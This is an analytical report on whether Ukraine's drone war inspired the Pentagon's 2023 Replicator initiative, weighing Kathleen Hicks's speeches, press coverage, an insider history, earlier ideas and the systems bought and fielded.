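# Was Ukraine's drone war the blueprint for the Pentagon's Replicator initiative?

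## The claim and who made it

Replicator was a US Department of Defense effort to give American forces several thousand cheap drones, uncrewed boats and similar machines within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense and the department's second-ranking official, announced it on 28 August 2023 at a Washington conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. By then Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for eighteen months, and both armies were flying small drones in very large numbers. Reporters and analysts immediately connected Replicator to the fighting in Ukraine, and a common account has since held that Ukraine's drone war inspired the initiative, or even served as its blueprint.

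### What Hicks announced

Hicks wanted "multiple thousands" of "attritable autonomous systems" in "multiple domains" (air, land, sea and space) within 18 to 24 months, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023). Counting from the launch, the deadline was August 2025 at the latest. She said the purpose was to offset China's advantage in mass, meaning the number of its ships, missiles and people. She would run the effort herself with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, would support them. She named no weapons and said the Pentagon would be "cagey" about details, above all towards China. She did not ask for new money in the coming fiscal year. In a second speech nine days later, she explained that the initiative would have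 to use existing budgets and authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023).

"Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for a machine cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it, though it may well survive to fly again. The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD’s Big Play to Build Thousands of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) adds that the term usually also means the machine is capable enough to matter on a dangerous mission. The Air Force had recently begun to say "affordable mass" instead, because "attritable" made it sound too willing to throw aircraft away. An autonomous system does some or all of its task without a human steering it. Hicks set a condition on that autonomy, quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023): "There is always a human responsible for the use of force".

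### Ukraine's drones in the summer of 2023

By August 2023, drones were commonly used in the war for surveillance, resupply and attack, and the two sides were flying thousands of them almost daily, according to the Lowy Institute's *Danger Will Robinson warfighting robots fast approaching*. Many were civilian models, such as the Mavic and Matrice quadcopters of the Chinese firm DJI. Others were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera and usually steer them straight into the target. Halpern (2023), in *The New Yorker*'s *A.I. and the Next Generation of Drone Warfare*, described Ukrainian hobbyists crashing tiny quadcopters into Russian weapons. The figure then in circulation for Ukrainian losses, about 10,000 drones a month, comes from *Meatgrinder* (2023), a study of Russian tactics by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services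 Institute (RUSI) in London. They gave it as a measure of Russian electronic warfare, the jamming of radio and navigation signals. They wrote that Russia had roughly one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front and aimed these systems chiefly at drones. The day after Hicks's announcement, Yuri Shchyhol, head of Ukraine's state communications service, gave a far lower figure of 40 to 45 drones a day, or some 1,200 to 1,350 a month, as Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) reported. He was counting only reconnaissance drones, which may explain part of the gap. The London estimate may also have been too high, or Kyiv may have been playing down its losses.

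On either figure, Ukraine was using up drones so fast that "multiple thousands" over two years looks modest. Its drones also had pilots, while Hicks was asking for systems that would keep working when "bandwidth is limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied", as The War Zone quoted from her August speech. The press accounts of the speech do not show her citing Russian jamming, though it is an obvious argument for such systems.

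### The two launch speeches

The fullest accounts of the 28 August speech include two direct references to Ukraine. Immediately after her remark about China's mass, Hicks said that Russia too had "seemed to have that advantage" before it invaded. *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* (Defence Connect, 2023) quotes the line in context. Her point that numbers do not guarantee victory does not depend on drones. In the other passage, she said that technology from commercial and non-traditional companies had proved it could be "decisive in defending against modern military aggression". Her examples were the Starlink satellite internet service, commercial satellite images and the Switchblade, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The War Zone also interpreted her comment that America does not use its people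 as "cannon fodder" as an allusion to Russia.

Only one of those three examples, the Switchblade, resembles the weapons Hicks was announcing, and it is an American product. Her list does not include the improvised quadcopters and FPV drones that most people associate with Ukraine's drone war.

She went further on 6 September, at a conference held by the newspaper *Defense News* in Arlington, Virginia. Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman have since written, in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), that the two speeches are best read as parts of a single launch. In the second she invited the audience to picture "flocks" of aircraft on many kinds of mission, "building on what we've seen in Ukraine". Larger planes might release them, or troops might launch them from land or sea. The phrase about Ukraine comes closest to saying that the war gave the Pentagon a model, but she applied it only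 to these aircraft. In the same passage she described three other uses without mentioning Ukraine: floating, solar-powered pods of sensors, ground vehicles that carry supplies and scout ahead, and satellites put into orbit by the score.

At the end of the month, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s small, disposable ‘Replicator’ smart drones aim to overwhelm China* (2023) quoted Hicks more bluntly. Russia had once had the advantage of mass, she said, "Yet we've seen in Ukraine what low-cost, attritable systems can do." The newspaper drew on several of her speeches without saying which one this came from. It was probably the September speech, because the wording about Russia differs from that of 28 August, and The Debrief reported that in September she used Ukraine's inexpensive technology to illustrate the same point. She said in that speech that such systems can "help a determined defender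 stop a larger aggressor from achieving its objectives". The description fits Ukraine and Taiwan equally well, which is presumably why she chose it.

The discussion of timing also centered on China. According to Halpern, Hicks herself raised the question in September of whether the Pentagon had new intelligence pointing to an imminent attack on Taiwan or on American allies in the Indo-Pacific, and said it did not. Halpern added that the 2025 deadline nevertheless matched the date by which some military analysts thought China could attack Taiwan. In Halpern's account, Hicks's remarks on this question had nothing to do with Ukraine.

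### How others put the link

On the day of the Replicator announcement or just after it, Byron Callan, a defence industry analyst at the research firm Capital Alpha Partners, told investors that the initiative signalled that the Pentagon had learned from the large-scale use of attritable systems in Ukraine. Breaking Defense quoted his note. He was interested in who would get the contracts and saw an opening for both newcomers and the big established contractors, but said he had no firm view on which companies stood to gain. He was interpreting the speech as an informed outsider and offered no evidence from inside the department.

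Defense Mirror, a trade news site, left out even the word "signalled". It opened its report by saying that the Pentagon had announced Replicator "Learning from the success of small, cheap and deadly drones in Ukraine". It later credited Russia with a "similar approach" before the invasion, in a sentence about inexpensive drones. In her remark about mass, Hicks had said that Russia seemed to have China's kind of advantage, more of everything, and the site seems to have mistaken this for a comment on cheap drones. The slip is small, but it shows how easily the press could turn a speech about Chinese numbers into a story about Ukrainian drones.

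Others were more careful. The War Zone called Ukraine's drones "one pointer" to what Replicator might produce and described the programme as much wider. The Lowy Institute commentary treated the war and the announcement as two signs that armies now needed drones cheap enough to buy in bulk. Halpern wrote that the war had "inadvertently" supplied a "proof of concept" for the idea that many small drones can overwhelm a sophisticated force. Her wording implies that the idea came before the war, and she named one person who already held it, Thomas Hamilton, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military. He and his colleagues had argued for several years for cheap aircraft working in concert.

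The Washington Examiner wrote that the Pentagon was "Taking another page from the Ukraine playbook". The phrase is the newspaper's own and refers to the Pentagon's approach to buying, which relied heavily on private companies, many of them new to defence. As a parallel, the newspaper cited Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said after a trip to Kyiv that about 60 firms were building drones there.

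In Congress, discussion of Replicator focused on China. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House subcommittee that oversaw military technology, opened a hearing on 19 October 2023 by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work. He said its purpose was to counter the Chinese Communist Party's greatest asymmetric advantage, "which is sheer mass".

By November the standard one-line description of Replicator included the link to Ukraine. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, introduced a panel discussion by saying that the programme "seeks to harness lessons learned from Ukraine" and from the growing commercial drone industry to level the field against China's army, but did not say which lessons. A few months later Hinote and Ryan (2024), in a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, judged Hicks's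 case for attritable systems "consistent with the evidence of modern battles". They listed Ukraine, Gaza, northern Israel and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which Azerbaijan and Armenia had fought a war with heavy drone use in 2020, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### What Hicks said in 2024

On 7 August 2024, Hicks briefly explained Replicator's origins to the trade group that had hosted its launch. She said the initiative "was born" because there was a military need, technology ready to scale up in time, a climate in which officials could take a chance on something big, and leaders intent on results. She did not list the war in Ukraine among these reasons. She mentioned it a little later, after citing the Switchblade 600 as one of the first systems chosen: "And we continue to incorporate lessons learned from Ukraine and elsewhere" (U.S. Department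 of Defense, *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*, 2024). Her wording suggests that a programme already under way was taking in lessons from the war, which is a weaker connection than the one Callan had drawn.

The Switchblade visibly linked Ukraine's drone war to Replicator. It was still the only Replicator purchase the Pentagon had made public, and its manufacturer advertised the weapon's successes in Ukraine. But the Army had been preparing to buy it anyway, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny* (2024) pointed out.

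Hicks made her fullest statement on Ukraine on 10 December 2024, in an address on the future of war at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (2024) paraphrases her as saying that the war had accelerated the use of low-cost autonomous systems alongside traditional forces, and that the Pentagon had embraced this trend through Replicator. This is the closest she came to a causal claim in these two years, though she said only that the war had accelerated the trend, not that it had started it. She also warned against drawing too simple a lesson about drones. As an example of old and new technology working together, she cited small drones that help gunners correct their aim in real time, and RUSI quotes her conclusion: "we need uncrewed systems, and 155mm artillery rounds". She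 added that the need to keep adapting to adversaries was part of the reason for a second round of Replicator, which would buy defences against small drones.

### Three claims in one

These speakers were making three different claims, often without separating them: that Ukraine prompted the initiative, that Ukraine showed cheap drones work, and that Ukraine supplied the design. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the other two. A military that had wanted such weapons for years might be encouraged by another country's war, and cite it in budget arguments, without having based its decision or its plan on that war.

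The claim that Ukraine showed such weapons work has the most support from people in a position to know. Hicks made it in her launch speeches, most plainly in the line about what attritable systems can do. Halpern's "proof of concept" and Hinote and Ryan's conclusion amount to the same claim.

Defense Mirror is the clearest source for the idea that Ukraine prompted the initiative, followed closely by Callan. Both were interpreting a speech in which Hicks had given a different reason. She never said in these speeches that the Pentagon launched Replicator because of Ukraine. Her remark in London about embracing a trend gives that idea some support, but her list of ingredients four months earlier counts against it and deserves more weight because it was about how Replicator came about.

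There is very little support for the claim about design. Hicks's "building on what we've seen in Ukraine" applies only to the flying systems in her sketch, and The War Zone's "one pointer" came with a warning that the programme was much broader. CSET's "lessons learned" could mean almost anything, from tactics to contracting. The word "blueprint" does not appear in the department's reports of Hicks's speeches or in the press coverage of them, and Gallagher did not use it when he opened his hearing. The nearest equivalent is "playbook", which a Washington Examiner journalist used to describe a way of buying from private companies.

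## How Replicator was conceived

The fullest account of Replicator's origins is the history that Hicks and Sherman published in June 2026 through Harvard's Belfer Center, which is roughly chronological and gives names and months. Both belonged to the small group that designed the initiative, so one would expect them to say so if Ukraine's drones had prompted it. They start instead with the Pentagon's trouble getting new equipment from the laboratory to troops.

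### A production problem

In Pentagon slang, a "valley of death" is a gap in which promising technology is abandoned because nobody funds the next stage. In 2021 Hicks asked Heidi Shyu, the department's chief technology officer, to map the route that new equipment takes. The map showed several such gaps: between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and an established programme, and between that programme and production in useful numbers. A new steering group counted more than 40 barriers. In April 2022 Hicks met companies and young Space Force officers in California and realised she was no longer hearing new complaints. The same month the Pentagon set up a small team, Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, to remove obstacles for selected programmes. Hicks and Sherman credit the team with bringing those programmes into service two to four years sooner on average. By 2023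 the gap between prototype and mass production troubled Hicks most.

Drones had repeatedly fallen into these gaps. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, could not understand why Air Force leaders were so slow to accept the Predator and the Reaper, remotely piloted aircraft used in Iraq and Afghanistan, as a lasting part of their service. Hicks saw first-hand his efforts to change this. Years later she watched the Navy scale down UCLASS, a planned carrier drone for scouting and strikes, and in 2016 Sherman wrote the budget testimony announcing that it would become a refuelling tanker. Hicks and Sherman accept that this may have been the wisest course for the aircraft, but these experiences convinced them that the services would not adopt uncrewed machines quickly unless someone at the top insisted.

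By 2023, the Pentagon had plenty of its own disappointments to react to, and outsiders had noticed the pattern too. Commenting on Replicator's announcement, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, a robot ship meant to carry extra missiles. It had made little progress in five years, and at nearly $300 million apiece it would cost a third as much as a new frigate. The Navy had also cut back the mission of its Orca robot submarine, from patrols of several months to short trips laying mines.

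The budget calendar explains much of Replicator's timing. Hicks saw the five-year plan beginning in fiscal 2025 as the Biden administration's last big chance to move money into autonomy. Congress would need evidence that the technology was ready, so she wanted visible progress before that fiscal year began in October 2024. That meant starting in 2023, regardless of events at the front in Ukraine.

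### "The Thing"

In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, recommended that the department's leaders concentrate on one "big bet", a single kind of equipment that they would field quickly so that its success would win support for wider reform. She had not yet said which weapons she had in mind. She first presented the plan as a "Trojan Horse", and later she and Hicks simply called it "The Thing".

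Several kinds of equipment could have served, but according to Hicks and Sherman, Hicks thought of uncrewed systems almost at once because she had long believed that their development lagged behind their usefulness, especially in the Pacific. Shanaberger asked trusted contacts in every service about the idea, and they were encouraging. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, supported it, and Hicks settled the goal and timetable at a private meeting with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

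The choice also matched a request from US Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), the headquarters in Hawaii that would fight a war with China. INDOPACOM had recently told Hicks and Grady how such machines might help it, and the machines were at the top of the list of things it had asked DIU to speed up. The planners therefore narrowed the project to attritable autonomous systems that could improve the American position against China's army in the near term. Hicks's meetings in Hawaii in July strengthened the case.

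The group still had to establish whether there could be enough of these machines within two years. It relied heavily on Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was then a deputy assistant secretary responsible for emerging capabilities. His staff could see programmes and prototypes across the services. The planners checked whether the current budget and the one already before Congress contained enough promising systems for the first twelve months, since they could write the second twelve into the next budget. They concluded that the plan was feasible, and the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains" came out of this analysis. By this account, the target was based on what INDOPACOM needed and what American programmes could deliver, not on the rate at which Ukraine was using up drones.

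The steering group's charter, signed on the day of the launch, set four conditions for any project the group took on. The services had to share an important problem, progress on it had to be too slow, the need had to fall within a single multi-year planning cycle, and commercial technology had to offer a way to go faster. Many kinds of equipment would have qualified. The charter mentioned neither attritable autonomy nor the name Replicator, so neither detail circulated widely before Hicks's speech.

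Hicks and Sherman worked on that speech for 19 days. It grew so long that they moved much of the material on Replicator into the second one, on 6 September. They describe the drafting in some detail but do not explain how the second speech came to include its phrase about building on what had been seen in Ukraine.

The leaders who would carry out the plan first met to discuss it a month after the launch. The regional commands for the Middle East and Latin America, among others, offered lists of systems they had already tried out. Hicks and Sherman date this meeting to "late September 2025", a misprint for 2023. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), an official statement from that November, confirms that the steering group had been at work since September.

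### What the history says about Ukraine

Ukraine comes up four times in the history, each time in passing. Early on, Hicks and Sherman write that the COVID pandemic and industry's response to the Russian invasion helped to expose problems in American arms production that insiders already knew about, including labour shortages, fragile supply chains and slow adoption of software. Near the end, they say that Replicator arrived when the war "had exposed the fragility of the existing defense industrial base" and China's build-up had created urgency. In discussing Replicator 2, the later counter-drone round, they list the Iranian drones that Russia bought to kill Ukrainians among the dangers that worried Austin, alongside Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea.

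The remaining passage, the only one about Ukraine's own drones, explains why some people found Replicator's target unrealistic. Hicks and Sherman write that Iran, Ukraine and Russia now produce tens of thousands of attritable systems a month, but that in the summer of 2023 their efforts "had just begun to scale". If so, Ukraine did not yet offer a finished model of mass production to copy. This is hard to reconcile with the London estimate that Ukraine was already losing about 10,000 drones a month, because it must have been obtaining them in large numbers. But many of those drones were Chinese civilian models, so Hicks and Sherman could be right about domestic manufacturing and still understate how much drone warfare Washington had been able to observe.

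The insiders' own history never names Ukraine's use of drones as the model for Replicator. It does present the war as a test that American industry did badly in, which is still a form of influence, and one other account gives that influence more weight. In January 2025, Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* described Hicks trying to deal with a shortage. American companies made high-tech drones, but in small numbers, in large part because the Pentagon was a picky customer that often took more than ten years to get equipment from contract to troops. "The issue wasn't just for Ukraine", the article continues, before turning to China's ability to outbuild the United States. The wording implies that the shortage had first come up in connection with arming Ukraine. On that reading, the war helped cause Replicator by showing the Pentagon how few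 drones it could get. This is much more plausible than imitation of Ukrainian tactics, and it fits the insiders' remarks about industry.

### Ideas from before the invasion

The argument for countering China's larger numbers with uncrewed machines was already several years old when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), David Berger, who commanded the US Marine Corps until 2023, traced his own version of it to 2017 and 2018. He reasoned that America's technical lead was shrinking, that China's state-directed industry could outproduce it, and that autonomous systems were a way to "make yourself bigger than you are". By 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues were writing about using the amphibious ships they already had as motherships for robots. Hicks made essentially the same case in her launch speech. Berger was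 speaking from memory, but Force Design 2030, the reform plan he built on this thinking, was public well before the invasion, and Hicks had backed it with money.

Relevant hardware already existed too. In 2016 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office demonstrated Perdix, a swarm of tiny 3D-printed drones that was among the largest in the world at the time. Sherman, who picked the name Replicator seven years later, wrote the speeches in which Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, announced Perdix. The Air Force had also been flying the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet designed to be cheap enough to risk in combat, since 2019. The Valkyrie was a test model for an Air Force project to build a family of robot aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought that Replicator might speed up that project. Hicks ruled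 this out a month later, saying that those aircraft were not meant to be attritable.

Horowitz supplied the most general form of the idea, which he calls "precise mass". For decades guided weapons were so expensive that armies could have accuracy or large numbers, but seldom both. Cheap commercial electronics have weakened that trade-off, so even a modest power can now field many accurate weapons. Hicks and Sherman say that he had been advocating this kind of change for a decade when Replicator gave him an opening, which would date his argument to about 2013. He has since said, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Autonomous Ukraine*, that Ukraine is "the best illustration of that trend". The presenter introduces the war as "a blueprint for modern warfare", which is close to the popular claim about Replicator, but she is talking about war in general.

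These precedents rule out Ukraine as the source of the idea. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the war led the Pentagon to adopt it, because the Pentagon had known about swarms since at least 2016 without buying them in the thousands.

### How far to trust the insiders

Hicks and Sherman are defending their own work, three years after the event. They want Replicator remembered as a lesson in how to reform a bureaucracy, so their account would naturally dwell on committees and budgets. The Pentagon reviewed their text before publication. Some of the papers that would settle the matter are not public, including a classified white paper on Replicator that circulated inside the department before the launch. Hicks and Sherman also disclose that intelligence experts helped choose the initiative's public language with the Chinese military in mind. The emphasis on China in Hicks's speeches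 was therefore partly a message to Beijing and can't be treated as a complete record of her motives.

Even so, the history is consistent with what she said at the time. On 21 November 2023 she explained the choice of attritable autonomy to reporters (Defense Writers Group, 2023). She said that enough programmes were already under way, that the area mattered greatly to INDOPACOM and other commands, and that it would "move the needle with very low dollars". She spoke at length that morning about military aid to Ukraine, but she brought the war into her discussion of Replicator only once, when a reporter asked how far the technology was from swarms that could really act on their own. Her best example of how to get there was Task Force 59, an American unit experimenting with drones in the Middle East, and she then added that the Ukrainians were showing how fast equipment and tactics had to change.

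In its official statement nine days later, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) gave Ukraine more credit. It wrote that the war "illustrates the advantages that technologies like these can have" and showed what industry could do when asked to produce. In 2026, Hicks and Sherman concluded nearly the opposite about industry, although they and DIU may have had different manufacturers in mind. DIU staff had met Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, in Warsaw that October to learn how soldiers were using uncrewed systems, but Replicator had already launched. The statement also put INDOPACOM's needs first among the steps for choosing what to buy.

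T.S. Allen, an Army officer who became director of Replicator 1, ties the initiative to Ukraine more closely than any other participant. He had worked on Ukrainian issues for a year and a half, and at the Brookings Institution he recalled his frustration that the Ukrainian battlefield was "saturated with drones" when American motor pools were not, and that Ukrainians updated software in days or weeks while the Pentagon took months or years. He joined Replicator because it promised to address both problems. In December 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months* quoted Aditi Kumar, the DIU deputy director who recruited Allen, as saying that Ukraine's experience showed the need for software upgrades every three to four weeks.

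Allen and Kumar are both good sources on how Ukraine affected Replicator once it had begun, but neither was in the group that conceived it. Allen joined in late 2023, and Kumar took up her post at the September steering meeting. Kumar told the Brookings audience that the definitive account of Replicator's origins would come from Hicks, who had said in her London speech that the war accelerated an existing trend.

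Influence of that kind may not appear in a charter or a budget. Everyone whom Shanaberger consulted in the summer of 2023 had spent more than a year watching drones destroy Russian armour, and this probably made some of them readier to agree. INDOPACOM's request, which carried great weight in the choice of drones, is harder to assess because Hicks and Sherman do not explain how the command's officers came to want them. Berger's recollections suggest that Marines in the Pacific were thinking along these lines long before the invasion, but the command may also have drawn on Ukraine when it wrote its list.

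## What Replicator bought, compared with what Ukraine uses

Even if the idea behind Replicator was older than the war, the Pentagon could still have bought weapons like Ukraine's for it. Officials have named only some of the systems they bought, but enough to compare them with Ukraine's by type. Budgets and production figures give a rough idea of price and quantity.

### The machines on the public list

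Hicks announced the first Replicator systems in May 2024. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) names one product, the Switchblade 600, and gives only broad categories for the rest, which are uncrewed boats, aerial drones and defences against drones. The Pentagon named four more systems that November in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) adds an uncrewed submarine, citing press reports.

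| System | Maker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition for destroying armour |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition, on trial with the Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Scout drone for Army companies |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Scout drone for Army companies |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Four firms with rival prototypes | Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper |
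| Dive-LD (reported) | Anduril | Uncrewed submarine |

The two scout drones come closest to Ukrainian practice. They let a company of soldiers search for targets from the air, much as Ukrainians do with their Mavics. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said in the November announcement that "Ukraine has demonstrated the value of small, attritable drones on the battlefield".

The Switchblade 600 does roughly the same job as an FPV drone but is much more elaborate. Nothing on Replicator's public list is as simple as an FPV or as easy to adapt to different jobs. A Switchblade 600 round weighs 65 pounds (about 30 kilograms), can circle for 40 minutes and has a range of more than 40 kilometres, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s fiscal 2026 budget proposal aims to equip infantry brigades*. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes the standard Ukrainian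 FPV as a simple quadcopter in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Ukrainians classify these drones mainly by propeller size, which was usually seven inches early in the invasion and later nine or ten, so that the drones could carry more and fly further. Soldiers can turn the same airframe into a flying bomb, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what they attach to it.

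The secret part of the list may have more in common with Ukraine's arsenal. The Pentagon has said that it includes cheap long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels. Ukraine has used both against Russia, most famously explosive boats against the Black Sea Fleet. Allen, the former director of Replicator 1, told the Brookings Institution audience that the work at sea would be the initiative's most important result. He expected the US Navy to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. He also said the Navy had "kind of wanted to do that" before Replicator gave it a mandate to change how it bought the vessels.

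Ukraine did influence how the Pentagon developed the Switchblade. Kumar, the former DIU deputy director, recalled at the same event that the weapon was already in use in Ukraine while its maker, AeroVironment, was still making them in single digits. The Pentagon could therefore expand production while correcting the design from battlefield reports. AeroVironment has since said it raised Switchblade 600 output from 40 to 240 a month within a year.

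### Price and quantity

The Pentagon found about $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2024 and asked Congress for roughly the same amount in fiscal 2025. Kumar confirmed that spending was about half a billion dollars a year, so the two-year total was about $1 billion. Hicks never said how many machines she meant by "multiple thousands". If she meant between 2,000 and 5,000, the budget comes to between $200,000 and $500,000 per machine.

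Those averages overstate what the hardware cost. Kumar said that much of the money went into software, data libraries and testing, and some into prototypes that might never enter production. The averages also combine small scout drones with boats. However, a figure for the Switchblade 600 alone is not far below the range. For fiscal 2026 the Army requested about $68 million for 294 loitering munitions, 98 control units and some other items, under a programme that AeroVironment had been supplying with Switchblades. That works out to about $231,000 per munition, but the true price must be lower because the request also covers the other equipment. Kumar put American drones of the kind she had in mind at $150,000 to $200,000.

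An FPV drone in Ukraine costs about $1,000, according to Allen. Ukrainian industry figures support his estimate. OSW (2025), a study by the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, puts the 2023 revenue of Ukraine's drone makers at more than 44 billion hryvnias, or about $1.2 billion at that year's exchange rate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives 2023 output as 800,000 drones. That works out to about $1,500 per drone, which is plausible for a total that includes some larger, more expensive models. Ukraine's whole drone industry therefore took in slightly more in 2023 than Replicator had to spend in two years.

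Ukrainian output has roughly doubled every year since. Euromaidan Press counts 2.2 million drones in 2024 (Bondar has nearly 2 million) and at least 4 million in 2025. *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reported that Ukraine's defence ministry said in April 2026 it was aiming for more than 7 million this year. The target may have risen since, judging by the headline of TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. At 7 million a year, Ukrainian factories would need about six hours to build 5,000 drones, the top of the range assumed for Replicator. At the 2023 rate, they would have needed just over two days.

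Ukraine builds so many drones because they now cause most battlefield casualties. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, attributes 70–80% of battlefield casualties to drones of all kinds. The council is promoting its own country's industry, but its figure is compatible with Kirichenko's, which covers more types of drone. Both figures measure damage rather than the share of all strikes that drones carry out.

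### What reached American troops

In its January 2026 briefing, the Congressional Research Service wrote that only hundreds of Replicator systems had reached the field by the summer of 2025. It attributed the figure to "one former defense official" and linked to the Brookings event, so the official was evidently Allen. Allen said that hundreds had reached the troops by the time he left, about two months before the deadline, and that thousands more were on contract and still being produced. He called this "sort of mission accomplished", but it did not meet the standard Hicks set at the launch, which required systems to be fielded, not just ordered. Some of the thousands may have arrived by the end of August 2025, but the Pentagon has kept the total secret.

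Even hundreds of drones made a difference to units that had started with none. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over, received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator, and found them among his most lethal equipment in exercises. The commander's staff also spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought land forces probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered. A single Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month, according to a Centre for Eastern Studies estimate cited by Euromaidan Press.

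### Who steers the drones

Ukraine offered Replicator much less of a model for autonomy than its reputation suggests. Bondar uses the American military's definition of an autonomous system, one that can pursue a goal with little or no supervision in a complex and unpredictable setting. Drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, she found no such system on the battlefield in early 2025. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled every machine remotely. In August 2025 Allen said that most FPV drones were trailing a wire back to the pilot, which he would not have predicted eighteen months earlier. Radio jamming does not affect a wired connection, so the pilot could keep control without autonomy.

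Ukraine did have partial autonomy, mostly in the last part of the flight. A pilot locks onto a target on the screen, and software on a small chip then flies the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming breaks the radio link. In combat the lock works from about a kilometre away on average, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions. Bondar reports that this raises the chance of a hit from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine.

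Her numbers are consistent. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones for one hit, or five to ten at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones. The guidance would pay for itself even if the chip were expensive. Allen estimated that an advanced chip would add $1,000, doubling the price of the drone. A crew would then spend $2,000 to $4,000 on a target instead of $8,000 to $9,000. Kirichenko gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%, which would cut the number of drones only from two or three to just over one. The success rate without AI probably varies a great deal with the pilot's skill and the strength of the jamming, so it is much more certain that guidance saves money than how much it saves.

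Few drones had this guidance when the Pentagon was making its choices for Replicator. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production, although Bondar cautioned that the actual total might be much higher. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half, or about a million, of the drones they bought in 2025. She did not expect this to remove people from the decision to attack, and she told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" had not yet arrived.

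Replicator's planners concentrated on a different kind of autonomy, and the Pentagon spent heavily on it. The November 2024 announcement included software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of machines and keep them working together under jamming. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reported that Anduril, L3Harris Technologies and Swarm Aero would build prototypes of the software. Ukrainian engineers were mostly trying to get one cheap drone through the last kilometre, and their work on swarms was still limited to small experiments.

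The Pentagon also found the work hard. Allen's team needed about six months to gather the department's scattered data in a few places where developers could use it. Kumar said in 2025 that the problem became much more complex beyond about 30 machines, and that the Pentagon still had to get past that threshold. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones. The *Journal* also reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and that some were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. Kumar had acknowledged taking such risks, arguing that new firms would never build capacity unless someone gave them a chance.

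### The handover to DAWG

In 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole Replicator 1 portfolio from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under US Special Operations Command. It confirmed the move to The Washington Times (2025) that November. The move took the programme further from the Ukrainian pattern. According to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), DAWG was working on larger attack drones with longer ranges.

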